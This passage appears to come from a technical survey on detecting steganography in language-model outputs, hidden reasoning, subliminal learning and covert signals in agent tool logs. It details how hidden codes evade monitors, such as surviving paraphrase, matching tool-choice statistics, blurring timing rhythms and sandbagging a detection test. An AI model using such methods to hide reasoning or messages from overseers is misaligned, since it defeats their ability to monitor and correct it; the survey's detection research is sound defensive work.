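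Methods for detecting hidden messages have fallen behind methods for hiding them. The survey covers 148 hiding methods, and most of those that generate new text can work with large language models. Yan and colleagues list only five detectors that can be adapted to such models. One prompts ChatGPT with a few examples to classify a text, without any training. The other four fine-tune a language model by training a small set of additional weights, and some also use other information, such as a knowledge graph that records how things are related.

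Detectors are hard to rank because the field has no shared benchmark. Researchers often test on film reviews, tweets or news articles, but they use different language models, hiding methods and payload sizes. The survey repeats each paper's reported results without rerunning the experiments. It also lists unrealistic security evaluations among the field's open problems. The five detectors that researchers most often use to test new hiding methods date from 2019 and 2020, so a method reported to evade detection may only evade fairly old detectors.

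### Accuracy near 50%

Yan and Murawaki tested their own hiding method, which aims to leave the language model's probabilities unchanged, against fine-tuned versions of BERT and the related network RoBERTa. Both had an accuracy of around 50%, the same as guessing. Three people who judged 250 texts with messages and 250 without did no better, scoring 47.8% for texts from GPT-2, 46.6% for OPT-1.3B and 50.6% for Llama 2.

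*STEAD* (2026) reports a similar result for diffusion language models, which refine many positions in a text together instead of writing strictly from left to right. Its hidden-message texts had about the same average perplexity as ordinary ones. Several neural detectors, tested on 1,000 pairs of texts from each of two datasets, did no better than guessing at telling the two kinds of text apart.

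A result of 50% is ambiguous by itself, because a badly trained detector would get the same score on any method. One way to interpret it is to calculate the best accuracy that any detector could achieve. On a test set in which half the texts carry messages, a standard result known as Pinsker's inequality gives

accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ · √(½ · ln 2 · D)

where D is again the KL divergence in bits. Yan and Murawaki measured the average divergence per token for several methods on GPT-2. The table applies the formula to a text of 200 tokens, on the assumption that these averages hold throughout the text:

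| Hiding method | D per token | D for 200 tokens | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meteor, unsorted version | 0.0422 bits | 8.4 bits | no limit below 100% |
| Arithmetic coding | 0.00195 bits | 0.39 bits | 68% |
| ADG | 0.00016 bits | 0.032 bits | 55% |
| Yan and Murawaki's method | 0 | 0 | 50% |

If the last row is right, BERT and RoBERTa failed, but not because they are poor detectors, and a newer detector would fail too. For the other methods, longer texts give the warden more evidence. At 2,000 tokens, the limit for ADG would rise to about 67%, and the formula would no longer limit detection of arithmetic coding.

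Some messages are too short for the warden to collect that much evidence. On GPT-2, Yan and Murawaki's method hides an average of 5.93 bits per token. A 128-bit message, enough for 16 ordinary characters, therefore fits in about 22 tokens.

These tests compare the output of a hiding program with ordinary sampling from the same model. A model fine-tuned to leak secrets, however, has different weights from the original. Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) argue in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* that checking for a shifted distribution is not enough to detect this kind of leak.

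### Traces of imperfect arithmetic

Even a method with a proven divergence of zero can leave a trace, because the program implementing it has to round numbers.

Most hiding methods that use large language models are based on arithmetic coding, according to *OD-Stega* (2024). The program treats the message as a whole number and gives each possible next word a range of numbers sized in proportion to the word's probability. It writes the word whose range contains the message number, divides that range among the candidates for the following word, and continues until only one number is left.

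In an example from Yan and Murawaki, the message has 16 bits, so it can be any of 65,536 numbers. A word with a probability of 65% should be assigned 42,598.4 of them. Messages are whole numbers, so the word is assigned 42,599, which raises its probability to 65.001%. No warden could detect such a small error. The next word has a probability of 50% and leaves about 21,300 numbers.

The error grows as the range shrinks. If only ten numbers are left, every word's probability must be a multiple of 10%. A word that should appear 4% of the time covers only 0.4 of the distance between two whole numbers. If its range includes a whole number, the word appears 10% of the time, and otherwise it can't appear at all. Most of the words to which the model gives a low probability can therefore no longer appear.

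In *Breaking the "Provable Security"*, Cao, Wang and Hu (2026) use what they call "low-probability vanishing" to detect messages hidden by methods that have security proofs. Tailor and colleagues cite this work as evidence that implementations of theoretically secure methods can leave statistical artifacts.

An invented example shows why missing words can be much more revealing than ordinary rounding. Suppose a hiding program can never produce certain very rare words, and that these words together have a probability of 0.5% at each position in ordinary text. The warden flags every text that contains none of them. This test catches all the messages, because the hiding program can't write the missing words. Its false positive rate depends on the length of the text:

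| Length of text | Ordinary texts with none of the missing words |
|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 37% |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.7% |
| 2,000 tokens | about 1 in 23,000 |

The test is almost useless on a single short answer but works very well on a long document or on many short answers taken together. A single rare word in a text also rules out this hiding program, though not necessarily others.

Because the probabilities of the rare words became zero, the ratio P(x)/Q(x) in Cachin's formula is infinite for any output that ordinary sampling sometimes produces but the hiding program never does. D is then infinite too, and the bound no longer guarantees that the test will miss anything. In the earlier calculation, rounding a probability of 1/3 to a multiple of 1/65,536 gave a warden almost no evidence even after billions of words, because the rounding made that probability only slightly wrong.

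The warden needs to know how the ordinary text was produced, because many programs exclude unlikely words. The detector tests in *STEAD*, for example, allowed only the most likely tokens, which together made up 90% of the probability. Ordinary texts produced with this setting would also lack the rare words, so the test would flag all of them. The warden also needs the language model and preferably the prompt, since a word that is rare in one context may be common in another.

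A sender can avoid most of the problem by calculating more precisely. Before each word, Yan and Murawaki use a secret key to shift the message number by a new random amount, so that it is no longer restricted to whole numbers. They also replace the standard number format with software that can keep as many decimal places as necessary. *Optimal Single-History Tokenization Disambiguation for Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography* (2026) calculates the effect of limited precision in one part of its method, the random choices made with 53-bit numbers. For texts of up to 136 tokens, the effect on the distribution is too small to raise any test's detection rate by more than 10⁻¹¹. This figure does not include rounding in the method's other calculations.

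A language model's numerical precision can also leave evidence in its outputs that could help identify the model. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues inferred which number format a model uses from 20 log-probabilities that its provider had disclosed. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a 32-bit format, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a less precise 16-bit one.

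The way a text ends can also suggest that it carries a hidden message. *Optimal Single-History Tokenization Disambiguation* limits its proof to a fixed number of tokens and leaves open where a text should stop. Yan and Murawaki's program stops as soon as the text contains enough words for the receiver to recover the message, even in the middle of a sentence. The survey lists such abrupt endings among the unsolved practical problems. A warden could look for them without knowing the code, the key or the model's probabilities, by comparing how often a user's texts end abruptly with how often ordinary outputs of the same length do. A careful sender would let the model finish the sentence after the message was complete, provided the receiver could tell where to stop reading.

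## Detecting hidden content by its effects

Someone checking the reasoning a language model writes before it answers for hidden content has no sample known to be free of it for comparison, because identifying such a sample would already require a working test.

### The missing reference

Overseers read a model's written reasoning, also called its chain of thought, for signs that the model is planning something it shouldn't. Without a reference distribution to compare it with, they have mostly had to judge the reasoning by appearance.

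Appearance can mislead in both directions. Anwar and colleagues show a passage from o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, with such odd wording that it could be either a code or a harmless by-product of training. A good code, on the other hand, leaves text that reads normally. (So far the danger is mostly prospective. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, write that nobody has yet observed hidden reasoning in a production model, and found that models learn it much less easily than they learn to hide a given message.)

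### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues instead propose a test that measures how useful a text is to two readers. If the text contains a hidden message, a reader who knows the code (the receiver) should find it more useful than an equally able reader who doesn't (the sentinel).

The underlying concept is usable information. An encrypted escape plan contains as much information about the escape as a plain one, but a warden without the key can't use it. Usable information is therefore defined by the improvement in a particular reader's results. The auditor picks a task with known answers and a way of scoring it, such as the share of correct answers. Both readers attempt the task without the text and then with it:

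I_rec = U_rec(with the text) − U_rec(without it)

I_sen = U_sen(with the text) − U_sen(without it)

U is the best average score that the reader can achieve. The steganographic gap is the difference between the two improvements, and the normalised gap divides it by the receiver's improvement:

Δ = I_rec − I_sen

normalised Δ = Δ / I_rec = 1 − I_sen / I_rec

Suppose the text raises the receiver's score from 40% to 70% and the sentinel's from 40% to 45%. The improvements are 30 and 5 points, so the gap is 25 points and the normalised gap is 25/30, or 0.83. This means that about five sixths of the receiver's improvement is unavailable to the sentinel.

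The normalised gap is unreliable when the receiver improves very little. If the receiver's score rises from 40% to 42% and the other score rises from 40% to 41%, the normalised gap is 0.5, but a one-point difference could easily be due to chance in a test with a few hundred questions.

When an auditor suspects that a model hides reasoning from its overseers, the model is both sender and receiver. The auditor gives the reasoning back to the model and also to the sentinel, and tells both to answer without reasoning further.

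This test can detect even a perfectly secure method, as long as the message helps the receiver answer better. The amount of hidden information matters less than its usefulness, so a single decisive bit can produce a large gap. But the auditor must be able to replay the text to both readers, score their answers without real-world consequences, and see the effect before the test ends.

### What the gap measured in experiments

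Current models are poor at hiding their reasoning, so Anwar and colleagues simulated hidden reasoning. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, wrote out its reasoning on school mathematics problems. The model then acted as the receiver and got this reasoning back unchanged. A second copy acted as the sentinel and got a version with some of the words in Rot13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. Rot13 doesn't change digits, so the researchers first had the numbers written out as words.

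| Words in cipher | Receiver's score, without → with reasoning | Sentinel's score, without → with reasoning | Gap | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2% → 90.6% | 32.3% → 91.7% | −1.0 points | −0.02 |
| 30% | 32.3% → 90.9% | 32.2% → 82.4% | 8.3 points | 0.14 |
| 50% | 32.1% → 90.9% | 32.4% → 67.3% | 23.9 points | 0.41 |
| 70% | 32.3% → 90.9% | 32.2% → 47.6% | 43.1 points | 0.74 |
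| 90% | 32.3% → 90.9% | 32.1% → 32.1% | 58.6 points | 1.00 |

The gap matches expectations, but the experimenters built the difference between the two readers into the test. In a more realistic experiment, they trained small models to keep track of coin flips while penalising the words "heads" and "tails". One model learned to write "Sun" and "Moon" instead, and another also used "East" and "West". With the four-code-word model as the receiver and a model with no code words as the sentinel, the normalised gap was 0.92. It was 0.29 when the sentinel had learned only "Sun" and "Moon".

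The third experiment used a version of GPT-4.1 that the team had trained to reason in a cipher while planting a backdoor in a computer program. The task was to find the secret input that triggers the backdoor. After 5,000 training examples, the reasoning improved the receiver's score by 86.7 points. It improved the score of an ordinary GPT-4.1 by 77.7 points but that of the newer GPT-5 by only 30.3, so a more advanced model is not necessarily better at detecting hidden content. Anwar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1 may share tendencies with its retrained version, or that stricter safeguards limited GPT-5's gain.

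After 6,000 examples, the receiver improved by only 23.5 points and GPT-5 did not improve at all. The normalised gap between them rose from 0.65 to 1, although the plain gap fell from 56.3 to 23.5 points. An auditor should look at both numbers, because the normalised gap measures how exclusive the information is, not how much there is.

The result also depends on which question the auditor asks. When the team put all the words of the mathematics reasoning in cipher but left the digits in place, the sentinel scored 90.0% at picking out the answers and the receiver scored 90.6%, so an auditor who asked only about the mathematics would have found nothing hidden. But when the task was to tell whether the reasoning mentioned being part of a test, the receiver scored 95.2% and the sentinel 50.4%, where guessing gives 50%.

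### Rewording the text

The paraphrase test also relies on effects, but it needs no second reader. Suppose a model uses numbered lists to encode 1 and bulleted lists to encode 0, then reads these bits back later in its reasoning. Paraphrasing the text should destroy the code and make the model's answers worse, much as adding noise to CycleGAN's maps spoiled the rebuilt photographs.

The obvious way to detect hidden content by its effects is to reword each paragraph as the model writes it. Roger (2025), in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, found signs that this distracts the model. Asking a Claude model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, with no rewording, lowered its accuracy on mathematics problems by 7%.

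Roger therefore used retraining:

1. Collect 10,000 correct solutions to mathematics problems, with the written reasoning, from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
2. Have an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reword the reasoning and standardise its style.
3. Train one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model (the model before it learned to reason) on the original reasoning and another on the reworded version.
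4. Compare their accuracy on new problems.

The two copies did almost equally well. Copies trained to answer with no reasoning, or to count to 3,000 before answering, did poorly, so the reasoning was necessary and its benefit did not come only from extra time to compute. Roger concluded that hidden codes play no significant role in this model's mathematics.

In a later discussion, Roger gave a rough upper limit of about 7 percentage points for the contribution of any hidden code, whereas written reasoning as a whole adds more than 50. This limit holds if rewording destroys at least a fifth of the code, because the code's total contribution is then at most five times the observed loss (an implied 1.4 points or so). A loss of 5 points in a new model would be much more worrying, because the code could then contribute up to 25 points, as much as half of the total.

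Anthropic later used this kind of test on Claude Opus 4.6. Anwar and colleagues examined the assumption behind it, that rewording removes codes. They trained models to summarise loan applications and then decide on the loan from the summary alone. The right decision depended on whether the applicant was English or Welsh, which the summary could reveal only through a code. The applicant's finances alone predicted the decision about 70% of the time. The researchers tried six codes and two sets of instructions for rewording, a mild one adapted from Roger's and an aggressive one meant to disrupt every code:

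| What differs between English and Welsh applicants | Accuracy before rewording | After mild rewording | After aggressive rewording | Gap before rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or lower case | 100% | 100% | 61% | 52 points |
| Numbered or bulleted lists | 100% | 96% | 74% | 34 points |
| "Employment" or "job" | 100% | 84% | 38% | 28 points |
| Active or passive sentences | 100% | 50% | 52% | 27 points |
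| Neutral report, or one that complains of missing information | 100% | 100% | 95% | 48 points |
| Same facts interpreted favourably or unfavourably | 100% | 100% | 100% | 28 points |

Mild rewording left most of the codes usable, so unchanged performance in the paraphrase test doesn't rule out a code. The last two codes are in the meaning of the text, so a faithful paraphrase has to preserve them. Roger's upper limit does not apply to such codes, because rewording may destroy much less than a fifth of them.

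A drop in performance is ambiguous too, because a model trained on reworded reasoning may do worse even if the original contained no code. Aggressive rewording damaged the content of about 16% of the summaries. In one, it changed annual expenses of $18,742 to monthly expenses of the same amount. The reworded style may also be harder to learn.

The steganographic gap was clearly positive for all six codes, which is an advantage over rewording. But the sentinel had learned the loan task from 1,500 summaries known to contain no code, and the gap was invented for cases where such examples are lacking. The auditors also knew to ask about the loan decision.

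Rewording can also make a code readable to a warden rather than destroy it. For the coin-flip models, Anwar and colleagues trained a rewriting program to reduce the gap without changing the receiver's answers. The program raised the sentinel's improvement from 3.5 to 48.0 points and cut the normalised gap from 0.93 to 0.06.

### Weak sentinels, foreign languages and dormant messages

A positive gap does not prove that anyone hid anything. Anwar and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no fact reported through a noisy measurement. A receiver who sets a sensible threshold gets the answer right 69% of the time, while a sentinel that always answers "yes" is right 50% of the time. The 19-point gap arises because the sentinel is worse at the task, not because there is a code.

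A weak sentinel can also cause the test to miss a code. When Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model, was the sentinel in the Rot13 experiment, plain reasoning raised its score from 14.8% to 92.7%. It gained more than the receiver because it started lower, so the gap was −19.1 points. With a quarter of the words in cipher, the gap was −2.5 points, compared with +5.2 when the sentinel matched the receiver. Before trusting a gap, an auditor should therefore check that the sentinel and receiver do about equally well without the text. Trying several sentinels also helps, since a gap that persists with very capable ones is better evidence of a code.

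If a model reasons openly in Hungarian and the sentinel reads only English, the gap is large even though anyone who knows Hungarian can read the text. Translation would presumably close this gap completely. Something similar happened with the loan summaries that used capitals or lower case in their headings. They were longer and more cautious than the summaries the sentinel had learned from, and its accuracy fell to 47.8%. When the researchers had the sentinel rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose to 65.2%, which cut the gap from 52 to about 35 points.

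This case also shows that a large gap is not enough to meet the usual definition of steganography. A page of Rot13 is obviously not ordinary English, yet it can produce as large a gap as a perfectly concealed message, because the gap measures only whether the sentinel can use the content. To show that somebody concealed the content, an auditor also has to show that the text looks ordinary.

The opposite happens with a code that no person notices but any capable model can read. GPT-6 Astra deciphered most of the star pictures that Claude Fable 5.1 drew, so the gap would probably be small with GPT-6 Astra as the sentinel, even though a person sees only a lake at night. If the aim is to keep people informed, the sentinel should be a person, or a model that reads about as well as one. Anwar and colleagues suggest this to give the measure a fixed reference point.

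The hardest case is a message that the receiver does not act on during the test. The gap is then zero, however long the message is. A zero gap is sensible for a watermark that only names the company behind a model, but not for instructions to wait until next month. A message can also be useless until the receiver learns something else. Suppose the hidden bit encodes whether the answer matches the result of tomorrow's coin toss. The bit doesn't help the receiver today, but it gives the answer with certainty once the coin is tossed. Anwar and colleagues use this construction to prove that leaving one fact out of the test can make a real code invisible. Adding test tasks never makes evasion easier, but they also prove that for any finite list of tasks, there is a payload that none of them detects.

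A model that recognises the test could also answer badly on purpose. It would have to match the sentinel's improvement to bring the gap to zero, so Anwar and colleagues recommend keeping the sentinel's identity secret or using several sentinels.

### Subliminal learning

Some data has an effect only when a model trains on it. Cloud and colleagues reported the best-known example in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the usual procedure:

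1. A model, the teacher, receives a hidden instruction such as "You love owls."
2. It continues thousands of short number sequences. One reply begins 654, 823, 571, 298.
3. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. A second copy of the original model, the student, trains on the remaining sequences without ever seeing the instruction.
5. The researchers ask the student to name its favourite animal.

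The student model often names the animal its teacher favors. In one experiment, Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 sequences from a teacher model that favored cats, and one student answered "cat" 87% of the time.

A content check can't prevent this, because the filtered data contains no words to flag. Asking the student directly can also miss the change. Feng and colleagues found that many students, when asked for a favourite animal in one word, answered "Qwen", the model's own name, but still mentioned the teacher's animal in answers to everyday requests.

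The result depends heavily on the training method. The student that answered "cat" 87% of the time was trained with a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small, restricted correction to them. A student whose weights could all change answered "cat" only 3% of the time. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the whole effect to such adapters. Feng and colleagues disagree, because penalties on large weight changes also strengthened the effect, and with much more data it appeared without an adapter. They suspect that all these conditions push the student towards simple solutions, and that a general preference for cats is a simple way to account for the numbers. They report each method at the learning rate that produced the strongest effect, so their percentages are closer to a maximum than an average.

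### Does the student need the same base model?

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer through numbers between independently initialised models. Their theory is that when a teacher and student start with the same weights, a small training step towards any of the teacher's outputs also moves the student towards the teacher in other respects. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the instruction given to the teacher acts like a fixed push on its activations, which the student learns to reproduce.

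Later experiments show that a shared base model helps a great deal but is not necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small open models whose training history is public. They counted how often a student favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did. The controls had trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

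| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

All four shares are far above what chance would produce, but the effect is much weaker between unrelated models.

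Tang and colleagues also found part of the signal in the frequencies of the numbers. They counted how often the teacher started a reply with each number, then built new sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies, so the order carried no information. Pythia students trained on these sequences still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, and OLMo students acquired 5% to 36%.

This suggests a test that a warden could run without interpreting the numbers. The warden can generate as many ordinary sequences as needed by running the same model without the hidden instruction, which provides a reference distribution that doesn't exist for written reasoning. The test might do poorly on chatbots, because earlier studies found that similar replacements removed most of the effect in models trained to follow instructions. The warden also couldn't tell from unusual frequencies which animal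 the teacher was instructed to love.

The effect crosses between model families more readily when the training data is ordinary text instead of numbers. In a version called phantom transfer, the teacher answers everyday questions, and a judge that knows the teacher's secret preference removes any answer with even a subtle hint of it. Feng and colleagues report that people and models can still often identify the preference from the remaining answers. In those cases, the answers contained detectable signs of the preference that the content check missed.

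Traits much more complex than a favourite animal can also pass through numbers. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. In another experiment, a student learned from 4.5 million number sequences to answer in French after a female name. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses no text from a teacher. The student writes its own answers, and a judge with a trait only scores them. The trait transferred for some combinations of trait and model but not others, and removing the difference between the judges' scores stopped the transfer. A warden who inspected only the text would therefore not see the scores, which carry the trait.

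### Is an inherited trait a message?

The numbers meet part of the image-artifact definition of a message, because they vary with the teacher's instruction and a suitable student can recover something about it. An experimenter could also deliberately send two bits in a few thousand number sequences by choosing which of four animals the teacher loves.

In the usual experiment, however, nobody chooses the numbers to convey information to the student. CycleGAN's training rewarded the first network whenever the second recovered the photograph, but the teacher receives no reward when a student develops a preference for owls. The signal is therefore closer to a generation artifact that reveals the state of the model that produced it.

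The signal is also imprecise. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) examined how students trained only on numbers represent unrelated images, and found that 53 of 56 had shifted towards the teacher's trait. For owls and the colour crimson, the shift was about the same whether the teacher loved or hated them. Written answers preserved more of the attitude. When the teacher loved crimson, students named it as their favourite 65% of the time, compared with 3% when the teacher hated it. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), some students shifted more towards a related trait than towards the teacher's own. To be understood, a sender would have to choose traits that are hard to confuse.

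The steganographic gap is zero if the receiver and the sentinel are both copies of the teacher's base model and both are allowed to train on the numbers, because both then pick up the trait. The only "key" is the shared weights, and anyone who has them can use it.

Before using data from another model, a developer can test for such effects by training a spare copy of their own model on the suspect data and a control copy on similar data from a teacher without special instructions. The developer then asks both copies a wide range of questions. A difference between their answers would reveal an effect that no content check could find. The developer has to train the spare copy the same way as the final model, because the same kind of data produced 87% with one method and 3% with another.

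## Agent action logs: order, choice and timing as signals

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a search engine or a booking service. Its action log records every call in order, with its arguments and time. A warden can read every word in the log and still miss a message, because the agent can encode it in the choice, order and timing of its calls.

### Where a log can hold a message

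Suppose an agent plans a trip. It can get fares from either of two equivalent services, check the weather, hotels and museums in any order, and pause before each call. It can also list the fields of a request, such as date and destination, in any order. To test these freedoms, a warden turns each into a sequence:

| What the agent can vary | Sequence to test | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Choice among k equivalent tools | Which tool, for each call | log₂ k bits (1 for two tools) |
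| Order of m independent steps | Which of the m! possible orders, for each task | log₂ m! bits (2.6 for three steps) |
| Order of the fields in a request | Which of the possible orders, for each request | 6.9 bits for five fields |
| Delay before a call, with b distinguishable lengths | The delay in seconds | log₂ b bits (2 for four lengths) |

*AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system that runs agents, also lists output length and the decision whether to make a call.

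These signals differ greatly in reliability. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared them in a study of privacy. The researchers' website offered an agent four references, one of which matched what it was looking for, and assigned a different signal to each. The researchers then tried to infer from the agent's requests which reference it needed. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. When they received a signal, they were right 93.8% of the time if it was the choice of link, 73.5% if it was the number of requests, 67.9% if it was their order and 58.6% if it was their timing.

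The website set up the code in this experiment, and the agents were not trying to hide anything. But a deliberate sender would face much of the same noise, so the choice of tool is probably a better place for a message than the delay between calls.

### Timing tests from network security

Researchers have studied messages hidden in the timing of network traffic for over twenty years. Cabuk, Brodley and Shields (2004), in *IP Covert Timing Channels*, built a simple channel in which the sender and receiver divide time into short intervals. In each interval, the sender transmits a packet for a 1 or stays silent for a 0. With intervals of 0.06 seconds, the channel carried about 17 bits a second between two American universities, and nearly 98% of the characters arrived correctly.

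The gaps between packets are then multiples of the same interval, which makes the traffic unusually regular. The regularity test divides it into windows and calculates the standard deviation σ of the gaps in each one. It then compares every pair of windows i and j, with i before j:

regularity = standard deviation of |σᵢ − σⱼ| / σᵢ over all pairs

A low score is suspicious. If three windows have σ values of 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9, the score is about 0.03. Ordinary traffic comes in bursts, so its σ values might be 0.5, 4 and 2, which give a score of 3.3. With windows of 100 packets, Cabuk and colleagues measured an average of 4.6 for their channel and between 16.5 and 62.3 for six sets of ordinary traffic.

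Their other test, ε-similarity, sorts the gaps by length and calculates the share that differ from the next by less than ε percent. With ε set to 0.5%, the share was about 40% for the hidden channel and between 8% and 11% for ordinary traffic.

In a small trial, both tests detected every simple channel, although ε-similarity also flagged one in ten ordinary samples. The regularity test failed once the sender varied the interval or mixed in ordinary traffic. The ε-similarity test still worked at most thresholds when the interval varied, but it missed about 87% or more of the channels when half of the traffic was ordinary.

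In *Detecting Covert Timing Channels*, Gianvecchio and Wang (2007) proposed two tests based on entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable something is. The entropy test compares gap lengths with those in ordinary traffic. It divides the possible lengths into 65,536 bins, chosen so that ordinary gaps fall equally often into each. If a sender changes the lengths, gaps fall into some bins more often than others, which lowers the entropy.

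The other test measures how well earlier gaps predict the next one. It uses only five bins and calculates the conditional entropy, which is the uncertainty about the last gap in a run of m gaps when the others are known:

CE(m) = H(runs of m gaps) − H(runs of m − 1 gaps)

H is the entropy. Long runs cause a problem because most of them occur only once in a limited sample. The last gap then looks perfectly predictable from the earlier ones, even if the gaps are random. The corrected version adds a penalty for this:

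CCE(m) = CE(m) + (share of runs that occur only once) · H(single gaps)

The test tries different values of m and uses the lowest result. Gianvecchio and Wang compared both tests with the regularity test and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest difference between two distributions. They used samples of 2,000 packets and set each threshold for 1% false positives:

| Test | Packet or silence | Replayed gaps | JitterBug |
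|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 100% | 2% | 1% |
| Regularity | 49% | 4% | 2% |
| Entropy | 100% | 2% | 100% |
| Corrected conditional entropy | 100% | 100% | 4% |

In the replay method, the sender records real gaps and divides them into a short half and a long half. The sender then picks a random gap from the short half to send a 0, or from the long half to send a 1. The lengths look normal, but the random order is unusual because each gap in ordinary web traffic depends partly on the ones before it. The corrected conditional entropy rose from an average of 1.96 bits to 2.22, close to the maximum of 2.32. The message made the traffic too unpredictable, whereas the regularity test is meant to detect traffic that is too uniform.

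JitterBug is a device that leaks what someone types by delaying keystrokes by up to 20 milliseconds. The delays hardly change the order of long and short gaps, but they shift the gaps' exact lengths, which shows up in the fine bins. A warden therefore needs both entropy tests.

*Real-Time GPU-based Timing Channel Detection using Entropy* later applied corrected conditional entropy to live traffic to find channels that imitate a statistical model of the ordinary gaps between packets. Iglesias Vázquez, Annessi and Zseby (2017), in *Analytic Study of Features for the Detection of Covert Timing Channels*, compared detection features on ten published hiding techniques.

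Gianvecchio and Wang's tests rely on the idea that a timing channel must change the entropy of a process. They note that this applies to complex processes such as network traffic, but not to simple ones with independent events. In a simple process, a sender can copy the distribution of ordinary events exactly, and neither test can detect the channel.

### Regular beacons

Malicious software often contacts its operator at fixed intervals, which security analysts call beaconing. A periodogram can find such a rhythm among many other events. For N calls at the times t₁, t₂, … it calculates

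P(f) = (1/N) · |Σ e^(−2πi·f·tⱼ)|²

for many frequencies f. To test for a ten-minute rhythm, imagine a clock whose hand goes round once every ten minutes. For each call, draw an arrow of length 1 in the direction of the hand, then add up the arrows. Calls at random times point in all directions and mostly cancel, so P is about 1 on average. Calls exactly ten minutes apart all point the same way.

Suppose an agent's log contains 400 calls over about 17 hours, 100 of them exactly ten minutes apart and 300 at random times. At one cycle per ten minutes,

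P ≈ (100² + 300) / 400 ≈ 26

Random calls would reach this value at a given frequency with a probability of about e^(−26), or 1 in 200 billion, so the result would be convincing even if the warden had tried thousands of frequencies. But if the timing of each regular call varies randomly with a standard deviation of three minutes, P drops to about 1.7, which is unremarkable. The peak also blurs if the agent waits ten minutes after each reply instead of following a clock, because small delays add up.

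A strong peak in an agent's log may have an innocent cause, such as a scheduled task or a program that checks every ten minutes whether a job has finished. A perfectly regular beacon also carries no message in its timing. The peak can help a warden find an unexplained connection, but to find a message the warden would have to look at what varies from one call to the next.

### Choosing between two tools

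Take an agent that normally calls tool A 70% of the time and the equivalent tool B 30% of the time. A sender who uses A for 0 and B for 1 can hide 200 encrypted bits in 200 calls, but the mix then becomes about 50:50. If the calls are independent, the warden expects 140 calls to A, with a standard error of

√(200 · 0.7 · 0.3) ≈ 6.5

The 100 calls actually made to A are 40 below that, or about 6.2 standard errors. Chance is a very unlikely explanation.

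A more careful sender can keep the mix at 70:30. The most that each call can then carry is its entropy:

−0.7 · log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 · log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.88 bits

Over 200 calls, this comes to about 176 bits, enough for 22 8-bit characters. The number of calls to A looks normal, so the test detects nothing.

*AgentMark* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical way to do this and uses it to mark an agent's actions with its owner's identifier. In this example, the method would use a secret key to select 40% of the calls, and the agent would use tool A for all of them. In the other 60%, the agent would choose A or B according to the next payload bit. Tool A would still get 40% + 30% = 70% of the calls, and the log would hold about 120 bits.

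Real tasks usually offer less room for hidden information. Huang and colleagues embedded an average of 0.49 bits per step, or about 5 bits per task, on ToolBench, a benchmark for tool use. In the text-based household game ALFWorld, they embedded 1.2 to 1.3 bits per step, or 25 to 28 bits per task. The agents' success rates hardly changed in either case, but a watermark that simply favours certain actions, as in *Agent Guide* (2025), cut success on the standard ALFWorld tasks from 89.5% to 78.8%. The first noticeable sign of a crude code might therefore be that the agent performs worse.

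Keeping the right mix is not enough if ordinary choices depend on each other. Suppose the agent tends to stay with the same tool: after A it picks A again 85% of the time, and after B it switches to A 35% of the time. The overall mix is still 70:30. The table compares ordinary logs with two ways to hide a message:

| 200 calls | Calls to A | Changes of tool | Entropy per call, given the previous call |
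|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log | 140 | 42 | 0.71 bits |
| Message with the right mix but independent choices | 140 | 84 | 0.88 bits |
| Message that also copies the habit | 140 | 42 | 0.71 bits |

The number of changes in ordinary logs has a standard deviation of about 6, so a warden would easily notice 84. The replay method makes the same kind of mistake. A sender who also copies the habit avoids this mistake, but the limit falls from 176 bits to 141.

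The habit also affects the first test. Because the choices come in runs, the number of calls to A varies more between ordinary logs, with a standard deviation of about 11 instead of 6.5. This puts the 50:50 log only 3.6 standard errors from normal. *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) also warns that real agents' actions depend on earlier ones, so the usual formula understates the variance and produces too many false alarms. A warden should measure the variation between ordinary logs instead of calculating it from the formula.

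### What disturbs the baseline

All these tests compare a log with a baseline of normal behaviour, and an agent's normal behaviour can change for many reasons:

| Cause | Choice of tool | Order of steps | Arguments | Delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different tasks | Another tool suits the work better | Some steps must come first | Requests need other fields | The model needs more or less time |
| Model update | New preferences | New planning habits | New formatting habits | The model runs faster or slower |
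| Retries | Extra calls to a fallback tool | Repeated steps | Corrected values | Fixed waiting times create a rhythm |
| Server delays | The agent abandons a slow tool | Parallel calls finish in a different order | Little effect, unless requests time out | Waiting time adds to every gap |

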